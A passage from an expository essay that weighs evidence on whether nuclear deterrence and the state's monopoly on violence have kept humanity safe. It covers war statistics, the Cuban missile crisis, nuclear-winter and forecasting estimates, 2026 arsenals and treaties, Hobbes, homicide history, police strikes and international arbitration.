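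Other statistical methods do find a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the full range of battle deaths and found that 1950 was the most likely point at which wars became less deadly. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) found shifts in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. Counting deaths per head of world population also makes a change after 1950 look more likely.

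The political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined several measures of war and found no long-term decline in any of them. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, the chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of humanity in battle is about 13%. Braumoeller thinks that international orders, such as the Western one after 1945, keep peace among their members but make war with outsiders more likely.

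Pinker replied in National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike* that Braumoeller's count mixes trivial clashes with major wars. For example, the American missile strike on Sudan in 1998 was much less likely to escalate than the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The distinction matters for deterrence because the stability–instability paradox predicts that small clashes may become more common as large wars become rarer.

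None of these tests measures deterrence directly. They pool wars from all over the world, while nuclear deterrence should mainly affect wars between nuclear-armed states and their allies. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* quotes Clauset as saying that a model with information about who fought, where and why might detect a change in less than another century. But there have only been a few nuclear-armed states, so even a perfect model would have little data. The statistics are consistent with deterrence having a large effect on great-power war or none.

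### Cuba, 1962

Details of particular crises can help where statistics cannot. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove them. The Soviet Union had also sent four submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, and the American sailors hunting the submarines did not know about the torpedoes.

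On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near one of the submarines, B-59, to make it surface. Crew members gave differing accounts of what followed. Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and could not reach Moscow, and that he became furious and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. According to Orlov's account in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would die but sink all their pursuers. He then calmed down, consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

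The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial. In his only known public statement, also published by the archive, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced with exhausted batteries. He said that American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, fired more than 300 shells and dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights. History News Network, summarising his account, says that Savitsky lost his nerve. In Orlov's version, Savitsky controlled himself and made the decision after talking to both officers, although popular retellings say that Arkhipov alone vetoed a nuclear attack.

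Another captain, Shumkov, faced a similar choice. The officer in charge of his nuclear torpedo warned him that they needed permission from headquarters to arm it. The National Security Archive reports that Shumkov later told his subordinates he had never meant to fire the torpedo, because the explosion would have destroyed their own submarine.

Also on 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. A second American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy chose not to retaliate for the shootdown, and the next day Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

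Both leaders behaved much as deterrence theory predicts. They saw how destructive a war would be and made concessions to avoid it. Much of the danger came from people they did not fully control.

### A false alarm, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

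The satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. He reported a false alarm without being certain that it was one. Ground radar later found nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' missile warning.

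Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, and he could not launch missiles himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have doubted it or waited for radar to confirm it. No one can say how likely they were to launch, so it is hard to count the incident as evidence for or against deterrence.

### Waltz and Sagan

Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and in a published debate with Waltz, that such incidents expose a mistake in the usual theory. Waltz treats a nuclear state as a single careful actor, but military organisations run the weapons, and they follow routines, compete for budgets and hide their failures. Their interests can also differ from the state's. In the early 1950s, for example, some senior American officers favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The United States Air Force also kept its bombers on vulnerable bases until civilian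 analysts, including Wohlstetter, pressed it to change.

Sagan thinks accidents are unavoidable in complicated systems that leave little time to correct errors. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

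Waltz replied that none of these accidents led to war, because leaders had strong reasons to avoid one. He also thought that new nuclear states would have small arsenals, which would be easier to look after. Which scholar is right depends on how close the accidents came to starting a war. If ten incidents each had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 90%, but if each had a 10% chance, it was about 35%.

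### How much survival proves

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the annual risk of nuclear war were a constant *a*, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would be (1 − *a*)⁷⁷. The table shows this chance for three levels of risk. The third column gives the probability of each level for someone who thought all three equally likely in 1949 and has since updated on the absence of nuclear war.

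| Annual risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Probability of this risk level, given no war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 62% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 31% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 6% | 95% |

Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war is good evidence against an annual risk of 3%. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, a difference that matters greatly over the next century. The true risk also varies from year to year. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A one-in-three chance of nuclear war in that crisis alone would equal the total risk from about 0.5% a year over 77 years.

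Another problem is that only survivors can look back. If any nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone alive to check would find no nuclear war in the past, whether the annual risk had been 0.1% or 3%. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who ignore this will underestimate the risk of extinction. Teruji Thomas disputes the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). In a common example used to explain the disagreement, a prisoner who survives a firing squad could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss.

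This problem matters less if a nuclear war would leave survivors. Had a war in 1983 killed half of humanity, the other half would remember it. Nobody remembers such a war, which is evidence that the risk of one was not very high. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a war that would have left no survivors.

### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

The explosions in a nuclear war would not by themselves end humanity. Even a war between the United States and Russia would leave most people alive at first, because most of the world's population lives in countries that neither side would have much reason to attack. The death toll could rise much higher mainly through nuclear winter. Burning cities produce soot, which the heat of the fires may carry into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher, where it can stay for years. The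 Earth's surface becomes colder and drier, and crops fail even in countries that no bomb has hit.

Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in two 2007 studies that five million tonnes of soot would cool the world by about 1.25°C, and that 150 million tonnes would cool it by 7 to 8°C. The larger cooling would exceed that of the last ice age, which they put at about 5°C below modern temperatures. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues combined such estimates with models of crops, fisheries and livestock, using a world population of 6.7 billion.

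| War | Soot, million tonnes | People killed directly | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and do little to adapt. Critics also question how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated the fires from a war with 100 small warheads and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the world for long. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated district contained too little flammable material.

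Real fires have given mixed evidence about nuclear winter. In 1991 the burning oil wells of Kuwait did not produce the distant cooling that some scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, had feared, because the smoke stayed low. In 2017, however, smoke from Canadian forest fires rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as the sun heated it, much as nuclear-winter models predict. No one has observed dozens of modern cities burning at once.

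Extinction is unlikely even if Xia and colleagues are right about the worst case, since their estimate leaves about 1.4 billion people with food. Australia and New Zealand fare best because they export a lot of food and are far from the likely targets. For everyone to die, later disasters such as epidemics, further wars or the loss of industry would have to kill the survivors. Past wars are a poor guide to how well they would cope because, according to Cirillo and Taleb, none has killed more than about 19% of humanity, their estimate for the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century.

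Expert estimates of the chance of extinction are low but uncertain. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand. His category is broader than extinction, because it includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. Specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave these median estimates for the period up to 2100:

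| Outcome of nuclear war | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of the chance that a nuclear catastrophe on this scale would lead to human extinction, about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the specialists. In 2024 the same institute published a survey about smaller disasters, in which the median specialist gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These are all judgements about something that has never happened, so they show what informed people believe more than how large the risk is.

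Even so, they weaken the second premise. If a nuclear catastrophe would certainly have happened since 1949 without deterrence, humanity would still have had a roughly 93% to 98% chance of surviving it, on the tournament's figures. Deterrence may have saved hundreds of millions or even billions of lives, but humanity has avoided extinction for other reasons. People are numerous and live almost everywhere, and no government with nuclear weapons has tried to kill everyone. An enemy that hunted down the survivors would remove much of this protection.

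Nuclear weapons also created the danger that they are supposed to contain. They could make great-power war much rarer and still increase the expected number of deaths, because such a war could kill far more people. Suppose, for illustration, that without them the great powers would have a 2% chance each year of a war that killed 50 million people, an average of one million deaths a year. If nuclear weapons cut the chance to 0.5% but raised the death toll to one billion, the average would rise to five million.

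### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

The world's nuclear arsenals are much smaller than at their peak in the 1980s, when they held about 70,000 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimated a total of 12,187 in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. These stockpiles held roughly 130 more warheads than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert, which leaves little time to check whether an alarm is false.

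Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable warheads. China has around 620 and is adding warheads faster than any other country, but even if it had 1,000 by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now. In March 2026 France announced that it would build more warheads and stop publishing the size of its arsenal. The United States is planning a missile shield, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. SIPRI expects the total number of warheads, which has long been falling, to start rising in the coming years.

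The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further, so by the time the treaty expired each country relied largely on its own intelligence.

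Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. The talks produced no successor treaty. Russia says the United States never answered its offer to keep the warhead limits for another year, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states forgo nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers work towards disarmament. In May, the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

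On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first joint summit of their countries' leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that officials had low hopes of a major deal. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits on their arsenals. Xi proposed a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis, but China still wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits itself.

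## The state's monopoly on violence

States have to deter one another themselves, because no higher authority punishes attacks. Inside a country, police and courts punish attackers on the victim's behalf. Hobbes made the classic argument for this arrangement in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as the English civil wars were ending.

Hobbes begins with the claim that people are roughly equal. Even the strongest person isn't safe, because the weakest can kill him by a secret plot or by joining with others. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want something that only one can have become enemies. A farmer with good land can expect others to band together and take it, and whoever takes it will then be in the same danger.

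The safest course is therefore to overpower other people before they attack. Hobbes thinks that even those who would be content with what they have must do this, because some people enjoy conquest, and anyone who only defended himself against them would not last long. People also fight for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. People who can't count on keeping what they make have little reason to farm, build or trade. He answers readers who think this view of human nature too harsh by pointing out that they lock their doors and chests even though laws and armed officers protect them.

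Everyone would be safer if everyone gave up the liberty to attack, but a person who gave it up alone would be exposed to attack. Promises alone do not help, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and people keep them only when they fear the consequences of breaking them. A common power that can punish anyone creates this fear. It also removes the main reason to strike first, because each person can expect it to restrain his neighbours.

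The argument depends on the assumption that a coalition could hurt even the strongest person. Someone whom no coalition could hurt would have little to fear without a common power, and so little reason to submit to one.

### What counts as a monopoly

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on violence. Others may still use force, for example in self-defence, but only where the state allows it.

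A state's monopoly on violence requires legitimacy as well as superior force. A state's force is legitimate in this sense if people accept its right to rule, even if its rulers are unjust. An occupying army may win every battle, but if the inhabitants think it has no right to rule, they will hide the people who attack it and avenge wrongs themselves.

A monopoly on violence also differs from law. Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no king or police, so a man who won his case had to enforce the judgment himself, with whatever allies he could find. Hobbes would have rejected this example, since he held that there is no law without a common power. A despot may hold a monopoly on violence but punish people on a whim.

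### How punishment by a third party changes the incentives

Suppose two neighbours face the same losses as the nuclear rivals with vulnerable arsenals, 100 from being attacked and 20 from striking first. Each strikes first if he thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%.

Now suppose a state imposes a penalty of 50 on whoever strikes first, and succeeds nine times out of ten. The expected loss from striking first is then 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65, so striking first makes sense only if the chance of being attacked is above 65%. That chance also falls, because the other neighbour faces the same penalty. If the penalty is 100, the expected loss from striking first is 110, which is worse than being attacked for certain.

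The likelihood of punishment matters as much as its severity. If the state punishes only one attacker in ten, the penalty of 50 lowers the expected payoff of striking first by only 5, and the neighbours are almost as nervous as before.

Punishment by a state also avoids two weaknesses of nuclear deterrence. An attacker cannot escape it by killing the victim, since the police will still be there. And the threat is easy to believe, because punishing one murderer does a state little harm and is part of its officials' job.

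Where nobody else will punish an attack, people need a reputation for taking revenge. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) describes a butcher in late fourteenth-century Zurich, Welti Oechen, who stabbed another butcher to death for calling his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter". Oechen paid the victim's family and went on living a respectable life. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, courts in much of Europe began to punish such killings as crimes instead of leaving the two families to settle them. A family that can leave punishment to a court has less need to avenge an insult or a death.

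### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

If Hobbes is right, killings should become rarer as states grow stronger. Eisner tested this by collecting about 390 local estimates of homicide rates from more than ninety publications, along with national statistics for later periods. The older estimates come from coroners' inquests, trials and lists of people whom cities had banished. In London, for example, royal judges recorded 145 homicides over the 25 years to 1278. That is about six a year in a city of perhaps 40,000 people, or 15 per 100,000.

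| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

Better medicine explains only part of the fall in homicide. In seventeenth-century Castile, about 37% of homicide victims died immediately. Even if modern hospitals could have saved all the others, the homicide rate would have fallen less than threefold, but Eisner finds a tenfold to fiftyfold fall from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. Most of that fall happened before doctors could do much for the wounded.

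The medieval figures are less reliable. The rate of 110 for Oxford in the 1340s is based on four years of records from a town of about 6,000 people, so it represents six or seven killings a year. The historian who calculated it left out two other years with fewer killings because he thought their records were incomplete. Eisner's database gives Nuremberg a rate of 20, but the rate drops to 7.5 if it includes years whose records list other crimes but no killings. On the other hand, perhaps only a tenth of homicides in early Amsterdam led to a trial, so rates based on court records may be far too low.

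Eisner himself doubts that stronger states caused the decline. Some Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants but remained very violent. England had few armed men to enforce the law, yet its homicide rate fell from about 23 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 1 in the late eighteenth, when Italy's was still about 9. London didn't have a modern police force until decades later. Killings also became rarer in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government. Eisner thinks that trust in the state, along with Protestantism and a weaker code of honour, may have mattered more than the state's power to coerce. This counts against a simple reading of Hobbes but agrees with Weber's view that a monopoly on violence has to be legitimate.

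### Violence in societies without states

Another test is to compare societies with and without states. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley did this in *War Before Civilization* (1996). Pinker drew heavily on Keeley's data in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, where he estimated that violence caused about 15% of deaths in prehistoric small-scale societies.

Rates of violent death vary enormously. Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) lists 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year among the Kato of California in the 1840s, and 20 among the Andaman Islanders. The rate among the !Kung of the Kalahari fell from 42 to 29 after a state established its authority over them. Many of the groups are tiny. The rate of 550 for the Goilala of New Guinea, for example, comes from 29 killings over 35 years among about 150 people.

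Critics say that these samples exaggerate prehistoric violence. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues in *Pinker's List* (2013) that several of the archaeological cases should be excluded. According to a summary of his objections in *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, some cases contain a single violent death, which is poor evidence of war, and others are duplicates or highly unusual. Our World in Data checked the sources and found no sign that Pinker had picked cases to suit his argument. But the samples could still be biased if researchers preferred to study unusually violent peoples and sites.

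Thomson and Halstead (2023), in *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, assembled a larger sample and separated hunter-gatherers from farmers. They consider Pinker's 15% much too high for people who lived before agriculture. In reply, Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, says that he was comparing societies with and without states, whether or not they farmed, and that their figures support him:

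| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers, from observers' accounts | 124 |
| Hunter-gatherers before agriculture, from skeletons | 103 |
| Subsistence farmers in small societies, from observers' accounts | 595 |
| Early farmers without states, from skeletons | 277 |
| World, 20th century | 75 |
| World, 21st century so far | 8 |

These estimates are rough. The observers' figures for hunter-gatherers come from only eight societies, and 52% of the pre-agricultural skeletons come from California. Thomson and Halstead also think better medical care might explain the gap between hunter-gatherers and the twentieth century.

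Farmers without states were far more violent than hunter-gatherers without states, so the lack of a state can't fully explain the farmers' violence. Thomson and Halstead suggest that hunter-gatherers fought fewer wars because they had no fixed settlements or stores of food and could leave. If so, a monopoly on violence matters most where people can't easily get away from one another.

Societies with states might have lower death rates partly because they are usually large, though Pinker disagrees. Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* describes research on chimpanzees and humans, including 97 wars between states, in which larger populations lost a smaller share of their members to war.

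Weak states may do little to keep the peace. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) looked for head injuries and weapon wounds in 3,539 skeletons. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and proto-states appeared. It fell between about 3300 and 1500 BCE, as states developed courts and written laws, then rose again during the crises and wars of expanding empires that followed. The timing fits Hobbes's argument, although Baten and colleagues do not claim to have shown that states caused the fall.

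### When the police stop work

Police strikes offer a better test of cause and effect, because policing changes within days while most other things stay the same. Brazil has had many, including one in the state of Ceará in 2020. In *What happens when the police go on strike?*, Aziani (2022) used weekly homicide counts since January 2015 to forecast how many killings there would have been in Ceará without the strike. The actual number was 110% to 250% higher than the forecasts.

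Studies of many strikes find smaller effects. Mancha compared daily deaths in Brazilian states with and without strikes between 2000 and 2020. During strikes by the military police, who patrol the streets, homicides were 45% above average, mainly because of shootings in public places. Deaths were 65% above average on the second and third days of a strike. Cardoso and Resende's *Police and Crime* (2018) covers 3,597 municipalities from 2010 to 2014 and estimates the increase at 16%. It combines data over longer periods and larger areas, which would dilute the effect of a short strike.

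These results are good evidence that policing prevents killings in places with armed gangs. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a state disappeared for good. People might slowly build other ways to keep order, or gangs might grow into armies.

### Order without the police

*Order without Law* (1991), by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, describes how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, settled most of their disputes without the state. Straying cattle often damaged fences and crops. The law made the cattle's owner liable in some parts of the county but not in others, but residents mostly ignored the difference. They thought a good neighbour should control his animals and make up for any damage, and they kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom a favour. They rarely sued. Someone who refused to behave faced gossip first, and later perhaps threats against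 his cattle.

This worked because the neighbours knew one another, expected to keep living side by side, and could easily find out who had behaved badly. They turned to the law more often when they dealt with strangers or when a lot of money was at stake. They also lived in a state that punished murder, so a quarrel over a fence was unlikely to become a feud. Ellickson's ranchers are good evidence that people can contain small disputes without officials, but weaker evidence that they could do without a state.

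### Restraining the enforcer

A government strong enough to stop its subjects from killing one another can also kill them. Under the Khmer Rouge, about a fifth of Cambodia's people died from execution, hunger and overwork in less than four years. That is roughly 5,000 deaths per 100,000 people a year, more than three times the rate for the Kato. Pinker accepts that tyrannies can kill on a massive scale, but points out that more of the atrocities on Matthew White's list of history's hundred worst came from a breakdown of authority than from its exercise. But White's comparison counts atrocities rather than deaths, so tyrannies could still have killed more people if their atrocities were larger.

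Civil war is a fight over the state's monopoly on violence. It is hard to end by agreement because a single state usually requires one side to disarm. If the rebels disarm, they must trust a government that will soon be able to break its promises. This is the commitment problem of the bargaining model. Barbara Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did.

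Self-interest gives a ruler some reason to protect his subjects. The economist Mancur Olson compared roving bandits, who take everything because they will not be back, with a "stationary bandit" who settles down and taxes the same people every year. The stationary bandit wants those people to prosper and will protect them from other thieves. But self-interest gives him no reason to spare a minority whose work he can do without.

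Constitutions add to this protection by dividing power. If one body controls the money, another commands the troops and a third judges disputes, a would-be tyrant has to win over or defeat several groups of officials. The division fails if nobody acts when one body oversteps its powers.

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) examines when citizens will resist a ruler. In its model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can survive opposition from one but not from both. Suppose, using invented figures, that each group has 8 units and the ruler seizes 3 from group A. A group that resists loses 1 unit by doing so, and the ruler backs down only if both resist.

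| | Group A ends with | Group B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group resists | 5 | 8 |
| Only A resists | 4 | 8 |
| Both resist | 7 | 7 |

Group B does better by staying out, and A then does better by giving in. B has more reason to help A if it fears the ruler will rob it next. Suppose helping A now would prevent a later seizure of 3 from B. B loses 1 by helping, so helping is worthwhile if B thinks the chance of that seizure is above one in three. But the ruler may be able to buy B's loyalty with a share of what he took from A.

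Groups willing to help each other may still disagree about what counts as an abuse. Weingast argues that a constitution can provide a focal point, an obvious line or rule that people can settle on because each expects the others to see it too. If the ruler crosses that line, each group can expect the other to resist. Weingast calls such a constitution self-enforcing because it does not need an authority stronger than the ruler to uphold it. His example is England, where the Tories tolerated royal abuses against their rivals, the Whigs, until James II turned on the Tories as well. The two parties joined to remove him in 1688, and the settlement that followed set out what a king may not do.

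Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, elite troops in Moscow balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. A single refusal may not be enough to stop a ruler. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government replaced him and other soldiers obeyed. A ruler whose machines could do the soldiers' work would not have to worry about soldiers refusing.

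### No monopoly above states

Hobbes knew that his solution worked only within a state. He wrote that kings stand like gladiators, with their weapons pointed at one another. He thought this caused less misery than disorder at home because each king protected his subjects' work. His argument is less reassuring now that some governments could destroy one another's cities in an hour. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force, but each of its five permanent members has a veto and nuclear weapons. International courts have no police of their own.

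The monopoly on violence therefore cannot by itself explain why states have not destroyed humanity. It may have helped indirectly, since a government that controls its territory can keep nuclear weapons away from private armies and restrain its own forces in a crisis. But the same control also lets it raise armies and build nuclear weapons.

For a monopoly on violence to protect the people who live under it, three conditions have to hold:

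1. The enforcer is stronger than any coalition of subjects likely to form against it. Otherwise a large enough gang or faction can ignore the law or fight to replace the government.
2. The enforcer can find offenders and hurt them. This is usually possible with human beings, who have bodies that police can lock up and lives and property that they want to keep.
3. The enforcers depend on the people they rule, for example for taxes, soldiers and information. This is compatible with the first condition because a state's strength comes largely from other people's obedience. A government can defeat one rebellious group while the rest support it, but it will struggle to survive if most of its soldiers and citizens refuse to cooperate.

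## Courts, arbitration and treaties between states

States have no police above them, but they often let outsiders help settle their disputes. Tumonis (2014) separates diplomatic methods from legal ones. In mediation, a diplomatic method, an outsider carries messages and proposes terms, which either side may refuse. Arbitration and adjudication are legal methods that end in a binding decision. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept the decision of arbitrators, whom they usually choose themselves. In adjudication, they go to a standing court with its own judges and procedures.

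The main court for disputes between states is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, which the founders of the United Nations created in 1945. It can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, either for that case or in advance. Every member of the UN promises to obey the judgments in its own cases. If a state disobeys a judgment, the other party can appeal to the Security Council. However, the Council has never acted to enforce one (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, 2025).

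Since the nineteenth century, states have obeyed tribunals that could not force them to. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which captured or sank about 65 merchant ships for the Confederacy. The United States demanded compensation. Senator Charles Sumner put the damage from British support for the South at more than $2 billion, and some Americans thought Canada would be suitable payment. In 1871 the two governments agreed to send the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva, who soon ruled out the largest claims. In 1872 they ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million. *Adjudicating in anarchy*, a 2004 article by the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, notes that Britain paid even though the tribunal could not enforce its decision. The sum was around 4% of the British government's annual revenue, and a war with the United States would have cost far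 more.

### How a ruling can work without force

A tribunal examines treaties, maps and witnesses, so each side can learn something about the facts of the dispute from its ruling. This helps when the two sides disagree about who first occupied an island or what an old treaty meant, but much less when they disagree about who would win a war, because judges have no special knowledge of either side's army.

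A ruling can also act as a focal point, even if neither side learns anything from it. Ginsburg and McAdams compare many territorial disputes to Hawk/Dove, another name for the game of chicken. Suppose two states claim an island worth 10 points. If both press their claims, they fight a war that does 25 points of damage to each. Each has an even chance of winning the island, so each can expect 5 − 25 = −20. A state that gives way gets nothing, which is still better than fighting.

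Once an arbitrator awards the island to A, both sides expect A to press its claim, so B does better by giving way. This holds even if B does not respect the arbitrator and nobody threatens to punish B for disobeying.

If the disputed territory is worth 100 instead, a state that fights can expect 50 − 25 = 25. That is better than nothing, so a state that is awarded none of the territory will fight despite the ruling. An award that left the loser a third of the territory could still keep the peace, because the loser would get 33 without fighting, more than the 25 it could expect from war.

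El Salvador and Honduras settled a border dispute this way. They had fought a war partly over the border in 1969, with thousands of casualties. In 1992 the ICJ gave Honduras about two-thirds of the disputed land, roughly 300 square kilometres, and gave El Salvador the rest, along with two of three disputed islands. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, reports that both governments immediately announced they would accept the judgment.

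Rulings also give leaders political cover. A president may look weak for giving up land in a negotiation, but after a court ruling can tell voters that the law left no choice. Some leaders denounce a ruling in public and then carry it out. Llamzon counts this as compliance because the state acts as the court ordered and the speeches are for a domestic audience.

Defying an arbitration award can also damage a state's reputation. A government that has ignored one award will find it harder to persuade others to accept arbitration in later disputes that it expects to win. Like a reputation for carrying out threats, a reputation for compliance matters most when many more disputes lie ahead.

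### Law as a signal to punish together

Third parties can use a ruling to decide whom to punish. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, argue that law can deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer if people coordinate their punishments. Their model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. Suppose each buyer pays 100 and each delivery costs the seller 55, so an honest sale earns 45. A seller who fails to deliver once saves 55. If only the cheated buyer then stays away for one round, the seller loses 45, which is less than it saved, but if both buyers stay away, it loses 90.

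The buyers may disagree about what counts as a bad delivery. To act together, they need what Hadfield and Weingast call a common logic, a public way of reasoning that gives everyone the same answer about whether the seller did wrong. A court, a merchants' guild or village elders can provide one.

The buyer who received the goods also needs a reason to join the boycott. In the model, joining shows that this buyer still finds the shared rule worth supporting. If that buyer kept buying, the other would conclude that the rule had lost its support and would stop boycotting. The seller could then cheat either of them.

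The rules must therefore be public and stable, so that everyone can predict what will be punished. They must also cover wrongs against both buyers, or one of them would have no reason to help punish the seller. But only buyers whose help is needed get this protection. If two buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the model allows them to adopt a rule that ignores wrongs against a third.

A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to the case, and other states have usually left its enforcement to the Security Council. Garay and colleagues propose treating obedience to the court as a duty that each state owes to all the others. Any state could then respond to defiance with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. This would give more states the right to punish defiance, but a state would still have to think that punishing a great power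 was worth the harm to itself.

### Three rulings that the losers rejected

Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America, and the islands' owner could also claim a large area of sea. In 1971 the two countries agreed to arbitration by five ICJ judges, under the formal authority of the British Crown. The judges awarded the islands to Chile in 1977. Argentina's military government declared the award void and prepared to invade in December 1978.

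Argentina called off its planned invasion of Chile at the last moment, when Pope John Paul II offered to mediate. In 1980 he proposed giving Chile the disputed islands while limiting its rights at sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina did not sign a treaty on similar terms until 1984, after it had lost the Falklands War and returned to civilian rule. About four-fifths of Argentine voters supported the treaty in a referendum.

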